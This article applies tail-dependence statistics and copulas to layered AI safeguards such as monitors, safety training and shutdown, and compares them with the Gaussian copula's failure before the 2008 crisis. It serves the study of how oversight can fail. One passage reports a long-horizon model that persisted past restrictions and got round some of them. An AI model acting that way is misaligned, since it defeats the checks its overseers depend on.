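# Tail dependence between AI safeguards in extreme high-capability conditions

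## Safeguards, joint failure and the limits of an average correlation

Tail dependence is the tendency of several quantities to reach extreme values together, even when they look nearly unrelated the rest of the time. Two rivers in neighbouring valleys may rise and fall on different days all year and still flood in the same storm. Similarly, the protections around an AI system can fail occasionally and at largely unrelated times in ordinary operation, then all fail at once under some rare condition. The condition of most concern in AI safety is high capability, where an AI system is much better at planning, persuading or finding weaknesses than the systems on which its developers tested the protections.

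A *safeguard*, or layer, is any protection against harm from an AI system. One example is safety training, in which developers train the model (the neural network at the core of the system) to refuse dangerous requests. Others include tests before release, monitors that check what the system writes or does, and the means to shut it down. A *demand* is one occasion when the safeguards are needed, such as a request for help with a weapon, or an attempt by an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer by itself) to delete a company's database. Each safeguard either works or fails on a given demand, and its *individual failure rate* is the share of demands on which it fails. *Joint failure* occurs when every safeguard fails on the same demand. If any one working safeguard is enough to stop the harm, then harm requires joint failure, so the risk of harm depends on the probability of joint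 failure.

The scheme fits some safeguards better than others. A monitor may face thousands of demands a day, whereas pre-release testing faces roughly one per model, the decision whether to release it. A failure rate for a one-off demand is closer to a degree of belief than to a measured frequency.

### Why developers stack safeguards

No safeguard now in use is reliable enough to be used alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that skilled attackers still got past AI models' safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. Developers therefore use several safeguards at once, a strategy called defence in depth. The update orders these layers by stage: training, filters around the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's capacity to absorb whatever harm gets through.

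In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that probably no single safety measure will be the solution, so it layers several "such that all of them would need to fail" before an incident occurs. It takes this approach from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

The usual picture of defence in depth is a row of slices of Swiss cheese, a model of accidents from James Reason, who studied human error. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's metaphor as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same diagram for AI and describes defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing,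 which together substantially cut the risk of infectious disease although none of them works every time.

In the Swiss cheese diagram, assuming that the holes move at random is the same as assuming that the safeguards are independent. The diagram cannot be used to check this assumption, because it would look the same if the holes in every slice widened under the same conditions.

### Independence and the product rule

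Independence has an exact meaning in probability. Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one leaves the chance of the other's failure unchanged. For a set of safeguards that are independent in this full sense, the probability of joint failure is the product of the individual failure rates:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This product rule makes stacking safeguards attractive. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion demands, which is a hundred million times less often than the single technique fails.

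Dung and Mai next assume that the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do. The probability of joint failure is then 0.1, the same as for one technique alone, and the other nine add no protection. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so the difference between one in ten billion and one in ten depends entirely on how the failures coincide. Dung and Mai therefore go on to ask which techniques fail under the same conditions.

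Developers and their advisers seldom supply that information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the product rule as the claim behind layering and adds that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviews companies' plans for managing severe risks, scored one provider 10% on proving that its deployment measures suffice. The provider had asserted that if one layer is compromised the others remain effective, but had given no specific argument that the layers together would be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found the same habit in research on defences for language models, where people who combine defences tend to infer, without measuring, that defences with different mechanisms fail on different inputs.

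The product rule, which multiplies two safeguards' individual failure rates to predict their joint failure rate, is sometimes roughly right. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a layer of fixed text-matching rules and language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%, so the product rule predicts that both would miss about 1.4%. The actual figure was 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the product rule predicts 1.1%, but they both missed the same 5.2% of actions, nearly five times as many. The sample was too small to establish that the text-matching rules and the judge are independent, and no attacker was adapting to either. Still, the product rule worked reasonably well for only one of the two pairs, and the individual failure rates did not indicate which.

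### What a pairwise correlation measures

The standard summary of how far two safeguards' failures coincide is their pairwise correlation. To compute it, write 1 for each demand on which a safeguard fails and 0 for each on which it works, and take the ordinary correlation ρ between the two columns of ones and zeros. As Alotaibi and Ahmed set out, it fixes the joint failure of two safeguards exactly:

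P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule, and the second is a correction that vanishes when ρ = 0. For Yang's two judges, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.43. A positive correlation makes a second safeguard less helpful than the product rule predicts, but, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, the second still helps whenever it stops something that the first let through.

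Three or more safeguards can have low pairwise correlations and still be far from independent. In that case, the product rule can give a very inaccurate estimate of the probability that they all fail together.

### Three safeguards and a rare regime

In an illustrative example that describes no actual AI system, three safeguards each have an overall failure rate of 1%. The product rule gives a joint failure probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. On 99.9% of demands, conditions are ordinary and each safeguard fails with probability 0.00911. The remaining 0.1% occur in an *extreme regime*, a set of conditions in which every safeguard's failure rate is far above its usual level, and each safeguard fails with probability 0.9. Within each kind of demand, the three fail independently.

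The individual failure rate is still 1%, because the two kinds of demand average out to it:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.00911 = 0.0009 + 0.0091 = 0.01

For any two of the safeguards, the probability that both fail is

0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.00911² = 0.00081 + 0.000083 = 0.000893

If the safeguards were independent, the probability of joint failure would be 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.000793 higher, and dividing that excess by p(1 − p) = 0.0099 gives a pairwise correlation of 0.08. Most people seeing that number in a test report would call the safeguards nearly independent. Among ordinary demands alone, the correlation is exactly zero.

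For all three safeguards the sum is

0.001 × 0.9³ + 0.999 × 0.00911³ = 0.000729 + 0.00000076 = 0.00073

That is about one demand in 1,370, and some 730 times the one in a million that independence gives.

| Event | Probability on an ordinary demand | Probability in the extreme regime | Probability over all demands | Share of such events in the extreme regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given safeguard fails | 0.00911 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9% |
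| A given pair fails | 0.000083 | 0.81 | 0.00089 | 91% |
| All three fail | 0.00000076 | 0.729 | 0.00073 | 99.9% |

The result follows from when the failures happen, as the last column shows. Only 9% of a single safeguard's failures happen in the extreme regime, so its failure log consists mostly of failures under ordinary conditions. But 99.9% of joint failures happen in the extreme regime, which accounts for one demand in a thousand. Fixing each safeguard's typical failures could therefore leave the risk of joint failure almost unchanged.

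If one safeguard has failed, the chance that a second has also failed rises from 1% to about 9%, a modest link reflected in the correlation of 0.08. If two have failed, the chance that the third has also failed is 82%, because two coincident failures are strong evidence that the demand is extreme. The pairwise correlations don't determine this 82% figure. With three individual failure rates of 1% and three pairwise correlations of 0.08, the probability that all three safeguards fail can be anywhere from zero to 0.00089.

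The same failure rate and pairwise correlation can also produce a much lower probability of joint failure. Suppose that 10% of demands are somewhat hard, that each safeguard fails on 9.4% of the hard demands and 0.06% of the rest, and that failures are again independent within each kind. Each safeguard still fails on 1% of demands overall, and the pairwise correlation is still 0.08, but the probability that all three fail together is 0.000084, about a ninth of the 0.00073 in the extreme-regime example. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality cuts this probability about elevenfold. In the extreme-regime example, a fourth safeguard cuts the probability of joint failure by only a tenth, to 0.00066, compared with the hundredfold reduction expected under the product rule.

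An average correlation does not distinguish the two arrangements, because it pools all demands instead of measuring the worst ones separately. Statisticians have tools for studying the worst demands, including functions called copulas and a tail-dependence coefficient, λ.

### What a thousand tests would find

Suppose a developer tests the three safeguards on 1,000 demands drawn at random from the same mix the system will meet in use. The chance that none of these demands is extreme is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so more than a third of such test campaigns would include no demands from the regime that produces nearly all joint failures.

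The results of such a campaign would look excellent. Each safeguard would fail about nine times instead of the ten its long-run rate implies, a difference easily explained by chance. Any given pair would have about a one-in-twelve chance of failing together at least once. The developer would find no sign of correlation, because there is none among ordinary demands, and could report in good faith that the safeguards appear independent and that joint failure is a one-in-a-million event. The developer would need about 3,000 demands to have a 95% chance of including even one extreme demand. That one would be weak evidence about the others, and if all three safeguards failed on it, the record would show a single odd case among thousands.

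It is also optimistic to assume that tests randomly sample real use. Developers test the systems they have under conditions they have thought of, so they cannot observe a regime that arises only with a more capable system, however many tests they run. Bengio and colleagues make the general point in their 2026 report that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low.

OpenAI had a version of this problem in 2026 with an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. It kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had stopped, and it got round some of them. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth.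 This was not a full joint failure, because the company was monitoring a limited deployment and could step in. But it shows that a gain in one ability, persistence, can take a system outside the conditions its tests covered and weaken a barrier that had held against earlier models.

The three-safeguard example proves that a rare regime can dominate the risk while barely changing overall failure rates or correlations. It gives no reason to think that AI safeguards have such a regime. They would have one only if high capability greatly raised the failure rates of safety training, testing, monitoring and shutdown together, while the record from weaker systems still looked reassuring. Do the conditions in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe form such a regime?

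## Measuring how strongly failures coincide in the extremes

Most statistical measures of joint extremes apply to continuous quantities, such as the height of a river or the size of an insurance loss. A safeguard's record usually contains only passes and failures, so the first step is to treat each outcome as the observed result of an underlying continuous variable.

### Failure as stress above a threshold

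Suppose that each demand puts some stress on each safeguard, and that a safeguard fails when its stress exceeds a threshold. Developers can sometimes observe this stress. For example, a monitor may give every action a suspicion score and block actions that score above a cut-off. For a harmful action, a lower score then means more stress on the monitor, which fails when the score is below the cut-off. The stress on safety training is usually *latent*, meaning that an analyst has to infer it from the outcomes.

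A safeguard's failure rate determines where its threshold lies. A safeguard that fails on 1% of demands has its threshold at the 99% quantile of its stress, which is the level that the stress exceeds 1% of the time. If it fails on 0.1% of demands, the threshold is at the 99.9% quantile. Failures therefore occur in the upper tail of the stress, and safeguards fail jointly when all their stresses are in their upper tails on the same demand.

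### Copulas and Sklar's theorem

Let X and Y be the stresses on two safeguards. Write F(x) for the probability that X is at most x, G(y) for the probability that Y is at most y, and H(x,y) for the probability that both are true. A theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959 connects the three:

H(x,y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F and G convert each stress into a rank between 0 and 1, so a stress at its 99% quantile becomes 0.99 whatever its original units. The function C, called the *copula*, is the joint distribution of these ranks. It describes only how the two stresses depend on each other, because F and G already describe how each stress is distributed on its own.

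*The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) explains that the theorem works in both directions. Any copula combined with any F and G gives a valid joint distribution, so a modeller can hold the individual failure rates fixed and try different kinds of dependence. Conversely, every joint distribution has a copula, and if F and G are continuous, it has only one.

For safeguards with individual failure rates p₁ and p₂, the copula gives the probability of joint failure directly:

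P(both fail) = p₁ + p₂ − 1 + C(1 − p₁, 1 − p₂)

If the stresses are independent, their copula is C(u,v) = uv and the formula gives the product rule, p₁p₂. Any other copula gives a correction to the product rule, and the size of the correction can depend heavily on how far into the tail the thresholds lie.

### The tail-dependence coefficient

The *tail-dependence coefficient* λ is the limiting chance that one stress is extreme, given that the other is equally extreme:

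λ = lim P(Y is above its u quantile | X is above its u quantile), as u rises to 1

The two stresses have tail dependence if λ is positive and are *asymptotically independent* if λ is zero. The coefficient depends only on the copula, so rescaling either stress doesn't change it. A lower-tail coefficient, defined in the same way for very small values, describes how often the easiest demands for one safeguard are also the easiest for the other.

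Nobody can observe a limit. What an analyst can observe is the same conditional probability at a particular quantile u:

λ(u) = P(both above their u quantiles) / (1 − u)

If two safeguards each fail at rate p, the relevant quantile is u = 1 − p, and λ(u) is the chance that the second safeguard fails on a demand where the first has failed. If their failures are independent, this chance is p. In the three-safeguard example with a rare extreme regime, it was about 9% at an individual failure rate of 1%.

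de Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, write χ for λ and use a slightly different finite-level version, 2 − log C(u,u) / log u. It has the same limit and gives nearly the same values at high quantiles, but it isn't exactly a conditional probability. Anyone comparing published figures should check which version they use.

### How the copula families differ

The *Gaussian copula* is the copula of the multivariate normal distribution, and its one parameter for a pair is the correlation ρ. For any ρ below 1, λ is zero. To see why, suppose that X and Y are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that X takes a large value x. Y then has mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), so to reach x it must exceed its own mean by

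x √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations.

This distance grows in proportion to x, so the chance of covering it shrinks towards zero. A high correlation slows the decline but does not prevent it.

The *Student t copula* starts from the same correlated normal variables but divides both by one shared random number. When that number happens to be close to zero, both variables become very large in size at once. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, sets how often this happens, with smaller values making it more frequent. The coefficient is

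λ = 2 t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. Pappadà, in *Modeling dependence with copulas*, gives values for ν = 4 of 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.08 at a correlation of zero. The last value means that two stresses can be completely uncorrelated and still tend to be extreme together, because the shared divisor affects both.

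The *Gumbel copula* concentrates its dependence in the upper tail:

C(u,v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ)

At θ = 1 the stresses are independent, and λ rises towards 1 as θ increases. The *Clayton copula*, C(u,v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), has the opposite shape, with a lower-tail coefficient of 2^(−1/θ) and an upper-tail coefficient of zero. It would suit two safeguards that are under little stress on the same demands but fail on different ones. If an analyst measures strength instead of stress, the tails swap, and the Clayton copula then describes safeguards that fail together.

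A different mechanism produces the Marshall–Olkin family. *Marshall-Olkin copulas* derives it from a system of two components subject to shocks, each of which is fatal to one component or to both. Let α be the share of the first component's failures that come from the shared shocks, and β the same share for the second. With failure in the upper tail, the copula is

C(u,v) = min(u^(1−α) v, u v^(1−β)), with λ = min(α, β)

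If half of each safeguard's failures come from a *common shock*, a rare event that disables both safeguards at once, then λ is 0.5.

Kendall's tau measures overall dependence and isn't affected by the shapes of F and G, so holding it fixed makes the families easier to compare. It is the chance that the two safeguards rank two random demands in the same order of stress, minus the chance that they rank them in opposite orders. Every copula in the table below except independence has a tau of one third, so the safeguards agree on which demand is harder two times in three. Each entry is the chance that the second safeguard fails if the first has failed.

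| Copula | Each fails on 1% of demands | Each fails on 0.1% | Each fails on 0.01% | Limit λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 12.9% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 28.8% | 26.3% | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 41.7% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Marshall–Olkin, α = β = 0.5 | 50.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

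When each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance that the second fails when the first does can range from 2% to 50% for the same overall dependence. Copula families also differ in how much a developer gains by improving the safeguards. Cutting both failure rates from 1% to 0.1% reduces joint failure by a factor of 100 under independence, about 24 under the Gaussian copula, and only about 11 under the t copula. Under the t copula, the second safeguard therefore adds almost nothing to the tenfold improvement that the first achieves alone.

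Donnelly and Embrechts show the difference by simulating 5,000 points from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7 and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula with θ = 2, giving both variables a standard normal distribution in each case. The linear correlation was about 0.7 in both samples. Both values exceeded 2 at 43 points in the Gaussian sample and 70 in the Gumbel sample, and both exceeded 3 at one point in the Gaussian sample and five in the Gumbel sample. Counts of one and five are too small to be strong evidence by themselves, but the exact probabilities support them. On average, Gaussian and Gumbel samples of this size contain about 37 and 67 points above 2, and 1.2 and 4.0 above 3, so the ratio of Gumbel to Gaussian points roughly doubles between the two thresholds.

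The gap between the Gaussian and t copulas also widens when more variables have to be extreme together. Pappadà considers the daily losses on five investments, with a correlation parameter of 0.5 between each pair, and asks how often all five exceed their 99% quantiles on the same day. This happens about once in 51 years of trading under a Gaussian copula and about once in 5.6 years under a t copula with 3 degrees of freedom, which is some nine times as often. For two of the five investments, the t copula makes a joint excess only about two and a half times as frequent. If the losses were independent, all five would exceed their quantiles together once in 38 million years, so even the Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, implies a far higher frequency than the product rule.

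The choice of copula can matter even when events are not very rare. Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, considers two reinsurance companies that each have a 3% chance of default, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 between them. The probability that both default is 0.4% under the normal copula and 1.0% under the Gumbel copula. If the defaults were independent, it would be 0.09%.

### What the coefficient leaves out

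An analyst who knows only whether λ is zero or positive can tell little about how often safeguards with ordinary failure rates fail together. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9 is asymptotically independent, so its λ is zero, while a t copula with 10 degrees of freedom and zero correlation has a λ of about 0.01. But if each safeguard fails on 1% of demands, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed is 54% under the Gaussian copula and about 4% under the t copula. De Carvalho and Ramos make the general point that a zero coefficient includes cases in which dependence may persist at quite high levels before it fades.

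Coles, Heffernan and Tawn devised a second measure for those cases. de Carvalho and Ramos write it χ̄ and define it as

χ̄ = lim [2 log P(X > x) / log P(X > x and Y > x)] − 1, as x increases

after converting both stresses to the same scale. It lies between −1 and 1. If λ is positive, χ̄ equals 1 and adds no information. If λ is zero, χ̄ is normally below 1 and measures the dependence that remains on the way to the limit, with zero corresponding to independence. For a Gaussian copula, χ̄ is simply ρ, so an analyst can read it much like an ordinary correlation.

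An equivalent measure comes from Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*. They called it the coefficient of tail dependence, which invites confusion with λ, and wrote it η. It describes how fast joint failure becomes rarer as the safeguards improve. If each safeguard fails with a small probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ ℓ(p) × p^(1/η), with χ̄ = 2η − 1

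where ℓ(p) is a factor that changes slowly compared with any power of p. Independence gives η = 1/2 and hence p². Tail dependence gives η = 1, so joint failure becomes rarer only in proportion to p. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives η = 0.75, and joint failure then behaves roughly like p^(4/3). This means that each tenfold improvement in both safeguards should cut the chance of the second failing after the first by a factor of about 2.2. The actual factors in the table are 2.4 and 2.3, and the slowly changing ℓ(p) accounts for the rest.

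Ledford and Tawn's measure is practical because it reduces a two-variable problem to a one-variable problem. An analyst can put the stresses on both safeguards on a common scale and record the smaller one for each demand. Both stresses are extreme exactly when the smaller one is, so the analyst can then apply standard methods for the tail of a single variable. De Carvalho and Ramos warn that the simplest version of this method understates the uncertainty because it ignores the error in converting the stresses to the common scale.

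Data are scarce for all these measures. A higher quantile is closer to the limit but leaves fewer demands above it. Out of 10,000 demands, about 100 exceed the 99% quantile of a given stress and only ten exceed the 99.9% quantile. The second stress would also be extreme on an average of 0.5 of those ten demands under the Gaussian copula in the table, and on 2.6 under the t copula. Even if the t copula were correct, about one such sample in five would contain at most one coincidence, which the analyst could easily take as evidence for the Gaussian.

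The coefficient λ also describes only pairs of safeguards. De Carvalho and Ramos cite the reassuring result that, under standard conditions, a whole set is asymptotically independent if every pair in it is. But when pairs are tail dependent, λ does not measure how often a third safeguard fails with them. Suppose that rare shocks cause all the failures of three safeguards, and that each shock disables exactly two of them, with the three possible pairs equally likely. Then λ is 0.5 for every pair, but the three never fail together. Suppose instead that half of each safeguard's failures come from shocks that disable all three, and that the rest are independent. Then λ is still 0.5 for every pair, but half of each safeguard's failures coincide with failures of the other two.

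### Raw and latent correlation in pass-or-fail data

An analyst who has only a record of passes and failures can compute either the raw correlation between the columns of ones and zeros or the *latent correlation* between the stresses behind them. To estimate the latent correlation, the analyst assumes that the stresses have a Gaussian copula, sets the two thresholds to match the individual failure rates, and finds the value of ρ that reproduces the observed rate of joint failure. This estimate is called the tetrachoric correlation.

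The raw correlation can be much lower than the latent correlation, especially when failures are rare. If the latent correlation is 0.5, the raw correlation is 0.33 when each safeguard fails on half of all demands, 0.25 when each fails on 10%, 0.12 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. A raw correlation near zero between two highly reliable safeguards is therefore weak evidence that their failures are unrelated.

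Confusing raw and latent correlation also leads to modelling errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models gave wrong answers to the same mathematics questions, and found an average raw correlation of 0.53 and an average latent correlation of 0.78. A Gaussian copula should be given the latent correlation. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the raw correlation, which made the observed rate of joint error look 32 times the copula's prediction, when the correct ratio was about 2.5.

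The latent correlation has its own weakness, which follows from Sklar's theorem. The copula is unique only at the values that F and G take, so for two safeguards that simply pass or fail, the data can determine it at only one informative point. Any one-parameter family that can pass through that point fits the data perfectly. For example, suppose each safeguard fails on 1% of demands. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and a Gumbel copula with θ of about 1.10 both imply that when the first safeguard fails, the second also fails 12.9% of the time. No amount of pass-or-fail data at those thresholds could distinguish the two copulas. But if the developer tightened both safeguards until each failed on only 0.01% of demands, the second would fail in 2.3% of the first's failures under the Gaussian copula and 12% under the Gumbel copula.

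If a monitor and a second check both produce scores, the analyst can compute λ(u) at many cut-offs and see whether it levels off or keeps falling. This is a good reason to keep the scores as well as the verdicts.

### Why pairwise figures do not fix joint failure

With three or more safeguards, knowing exactly how every pair fails together does not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen proves this with two arrangements of three failures, and the table below lists the patterns in each.

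| Safeguards that fail | Probability in arrangement A | Probability in arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only the third | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only the first and second | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only the first and third | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only the second and third | 1/4 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

In both arrangements, each safeguard fails on half of all demands, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them. Every pair therefore has zero raw correlation and zero latent correlation, and any test of two safeguards at a time would show them to be independent. The product rule gives a rate of 1/8 for all three failing together, but the true rate is zero in arrangement A and 1/4 in arrangement B.

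The argument works at any failure rate, not just in the unrealistic case where each safeguard fails half the time. Given any joint distribution for three safeguards, we can add a small probability ε to the probability that all three fail, subtract ε from each of the three patterns in which exactly two fail, add ε to each of the three patterns in which exactly one fails, and subtract ε from the probability that none fails. The total is still 1. Each pair's joint failure rate changes by ε − ε, and each individual failure rate by ε − 2ε + ε, so both stay the same. The probability that all three fail rises by ε, and we can keep raising it this way until one of the patterns we subtract from reaches zero.

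Inferring joint failure from pairs therefore requires an additional assumption, and the Gaussian copula's is mild. In the earlier example with a rare extreme regime, the raw correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.41. A Gaussian copula with that latent correlation reproduces the failure rate of every pair but gives a probability of about 0.00018 that all three fail, a quarter of the true 0.00073.

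Chen also shows that the error grows with the number of layers. Suppose that a common shock disables all m safeguards on a fraction π of demands, and that otherwise each fails independently with probability a. Then

P(all m fail) = π + (1 − π) a^m

As m increases, the true joint failure rate falls towards π, but no lower. A Gaussian copula with the same individual and pairwise failure rates matches the true rate exactly at m = 2, but its predicted rate falls towards zero as m increases. The ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate therefore grows without limit.

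The Gaussian copula has a λ of zero, but in Chen's simulations a common shock caused much larger errors in its predictions than tail dependence did. With a Clayton copula rotated to place its tail dependence among the failures, and a λ of 0.71, the Gaussian prediction for 53 models was too low by a factor of 4.0. Raising λ to 0.84 reduced the factor to 2.6, because strong tail dependence also raises the pairwise correlation, which the Gaussian model takes into account. A common shock on 5% of cases made the prediction too low by a factor of more than ten million. Chen ran both comparisons with the raw correlation, which exaggerates such gaps, so the contrast between them matters more than their sizes. Tail dependence between pairs is a warning sign, but for a large set of safeguards it matters more whether some single event defeats all of them.

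### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often do these two safeguards fail together now? | Joint failure rate of the pair, or the raw correlation with both individual failure rates | Applies only at the present thresholds and on the present mix of demands |
| If one safeguard fails, how likely is it that the other has failed too? | λ(u) at the quantile that matches the failure rate | Few observations when failures are rare |
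| Do the two stresses stay linked however extreme they become? | λ, judged from the trend in λ(u) | Requires extrapolation beyond the data |
| If the link fades, how quickly does it fade? | χ̄ or η | Also requires extrapolation, and describes only the pair |
| Are the stresses on one pair more closely related than those on another pair with different failure rates? | Latent correlation | Assumes a Gaussian copula, which pass-or-fail data from one pair cannot check |
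| How often do all the safeguards fail together? | A direct count of joint failures, or the tail of the smallest stress where scores exist | Needs many demands, including extreme ones; no set of pairwise figures can replace it |

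## What the Gaussian copula missed before the 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, banks and credit rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate the probability that many loans would default together. Securities that the agencies rated very safe on that basis then produced some of the largest losses of the crisis. This is an unusually well-documented failure to foresee joint extremes, although the choice of copula was only one of several errors.

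### How a pool of risky loans became a safe security

A *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, is a security that pays investors from a pool of loans or bonds. The bank that builds it divides the claims on the pool into *tranches*, which take losses in a fixed order. In the typical division that Donnelly and Embrechts describe, an equity tranche worth about 5% of the pool takes the first losses, a mezzanine tranche worth about 15% takes the next, and a senior tranche worth about 80% takes the rest. Senior holders therefore lose nothing until losses exceed about 20% of the pool. The senior tranche might be rated AAA, the highest grade, even though the pool as a whole would be rated BBB, a middling one.

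The senior holders' safety depends on losses not coinciding. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and borrowers who default repay nothing. If defaults are independent, the chance of 20 or more, enough to use up the senior holders' protection, is about one in ten million. If the loans all default together or not at all, the chance is one in twenty. A AAA rating for the senior tranche therefore relies largely on an assumption about the dependence between defaults.

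### Li's model and why institutions adopted it

Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated default as a question of timing. Let T_A be the time until borrower A defaults, and F_A(t) the probability that A defaults within t years. Li joined these distributions with a Gaussian copula, so the probability that two borrowers both default within a year is

P(T_A < 1, T_B < 1) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A(1)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(1)); γ)

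Here Φ⁻¹ converts each probability into a threshold for a standard normal variable, and Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two such variables with correlation γ. Li pointed out that this latent correlation is much larger than the correlation between the default times themselves.

Li presented the Gaussian copula as one of several options and showed that CreditMetrics, an earlier J.P. Morgan system, already used it without calling it that. One of Li's examples is a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated, so a dealer could hardly price it without estimating the correlation.

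In practice, most users adopted a one-factor form:

Zᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

Zᵢ represents the value of company i's assets, Z is a market factor that affects every company, and εᵢ affects only company i. Z and the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables. A company defaults if Zᵢ falls below its threshold, so the lower tail is the dangerous one here. ρ is the correlation between any two companies' assets. Defaults are independent given Z, so all the clustering in the model comes from Z.

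Donnelly and Embrechts attribute the model's popularity to its simplicity, speed and ease of fitting, since users had to estimate only one number. One number was enough because of the tenuous assumption that every pair of assets has the same correlation. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, dates the adoption of Gaussian copula software by the three main rating agencies to November 2001 for Standard & Poor's, July 2003 for Fitch and May 2004 for Moody's. The agencies' methods mattered because many funds could buy only securities above a minimum rating.

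*'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), which draws on interviews with people who built and used the model, reports a further reason banks used it. Traders wanted to record the expected profit from a ten-year deal on its first day, because their bonuses depended on it. Accountants and risk controllers generally allowed this only if the valuation matched the model everyone else used. A trader with a better model would have seemed badly hedged and could have lost money for years while other banks kept pricing with the Gaussian copula. Even J.P. Morgan, whose staff developed the version that became standard, adopted it for its own valuations about a year later because everyone else had.

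### Clustering, inconsistent correlations and missing causes

Donnelly and Embrechts identify three defects in the Gaussian copula. The most basic is that it has a λ of zero, which makes defaults nearly independent far enough into the tail, whereas companies default in clusters during a crisis. Better data on the economy would not necessarily have solved this. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2006) found some evidence that US corporate defaults from 1979 to 2004 clustered more than the observable factors shared by companies implied. Defaults may spread from one company to another, or companies may share a weakness that nobody has measured.

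Another defect appeared when traders ran the model backwards, solving for the value of ρ that reproduced a tranche's market price. They called this value the *implied correlation*. Since ρ describes the pool, every tranche of the same pool should give the same value. But MacKenzie and Spears report that the most senior tranches always needed a higher correlation than the mezzanine ones, a pattern known as the correlation skew.

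A higher correlation makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely for the pool, so it raises the expected loss on the senior tranche and lowers it on the equity tranche. The skew therefore meant that investors charged more to bear extreme losses than the single-correlation model implied. Fear of a fatter tail would explain this, but so might the work and legal fees involved in buying a senior tranche. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees remarked that nobody would read the prospectus and pay a lawyer for an extra return of only 0.03%, however small the risk.

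The remaining defect is that the model contains no economic causes. Z represents the state of the market, but nothing connects it to house prices, interest rates or unemployment. A bank could calculate its losses if Z fell three standard deviations below its mean, but it could not use the model to tell whether a 20% fall in house prices would be that severe. Donnelly and Embrechts consider the lack of proper modelling and stress testing of the North American housing market a major contributor to the crisis. Many people at the time believed house prices could only rise.

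### The correlation crisis of 2005

The Gaussian copula first failed publicly in May 2005, for reasons that had little to do with joint extremes. On 5 May, Standard & Poor's downgraded Ford and General Motors to below investment grade. Many hedge funds had sold insurance against losses on equity tranches and bought insurance on mezzanine tranches, in proportions meant to offset each other. According to MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees, one large fund then began to close its position. This raised the cost of insurance on equity tranches and lowered it on mezzanine tranches, so other funds lost money on both sides of the trade. On some days, the standard model could not match market prices at any correlation.

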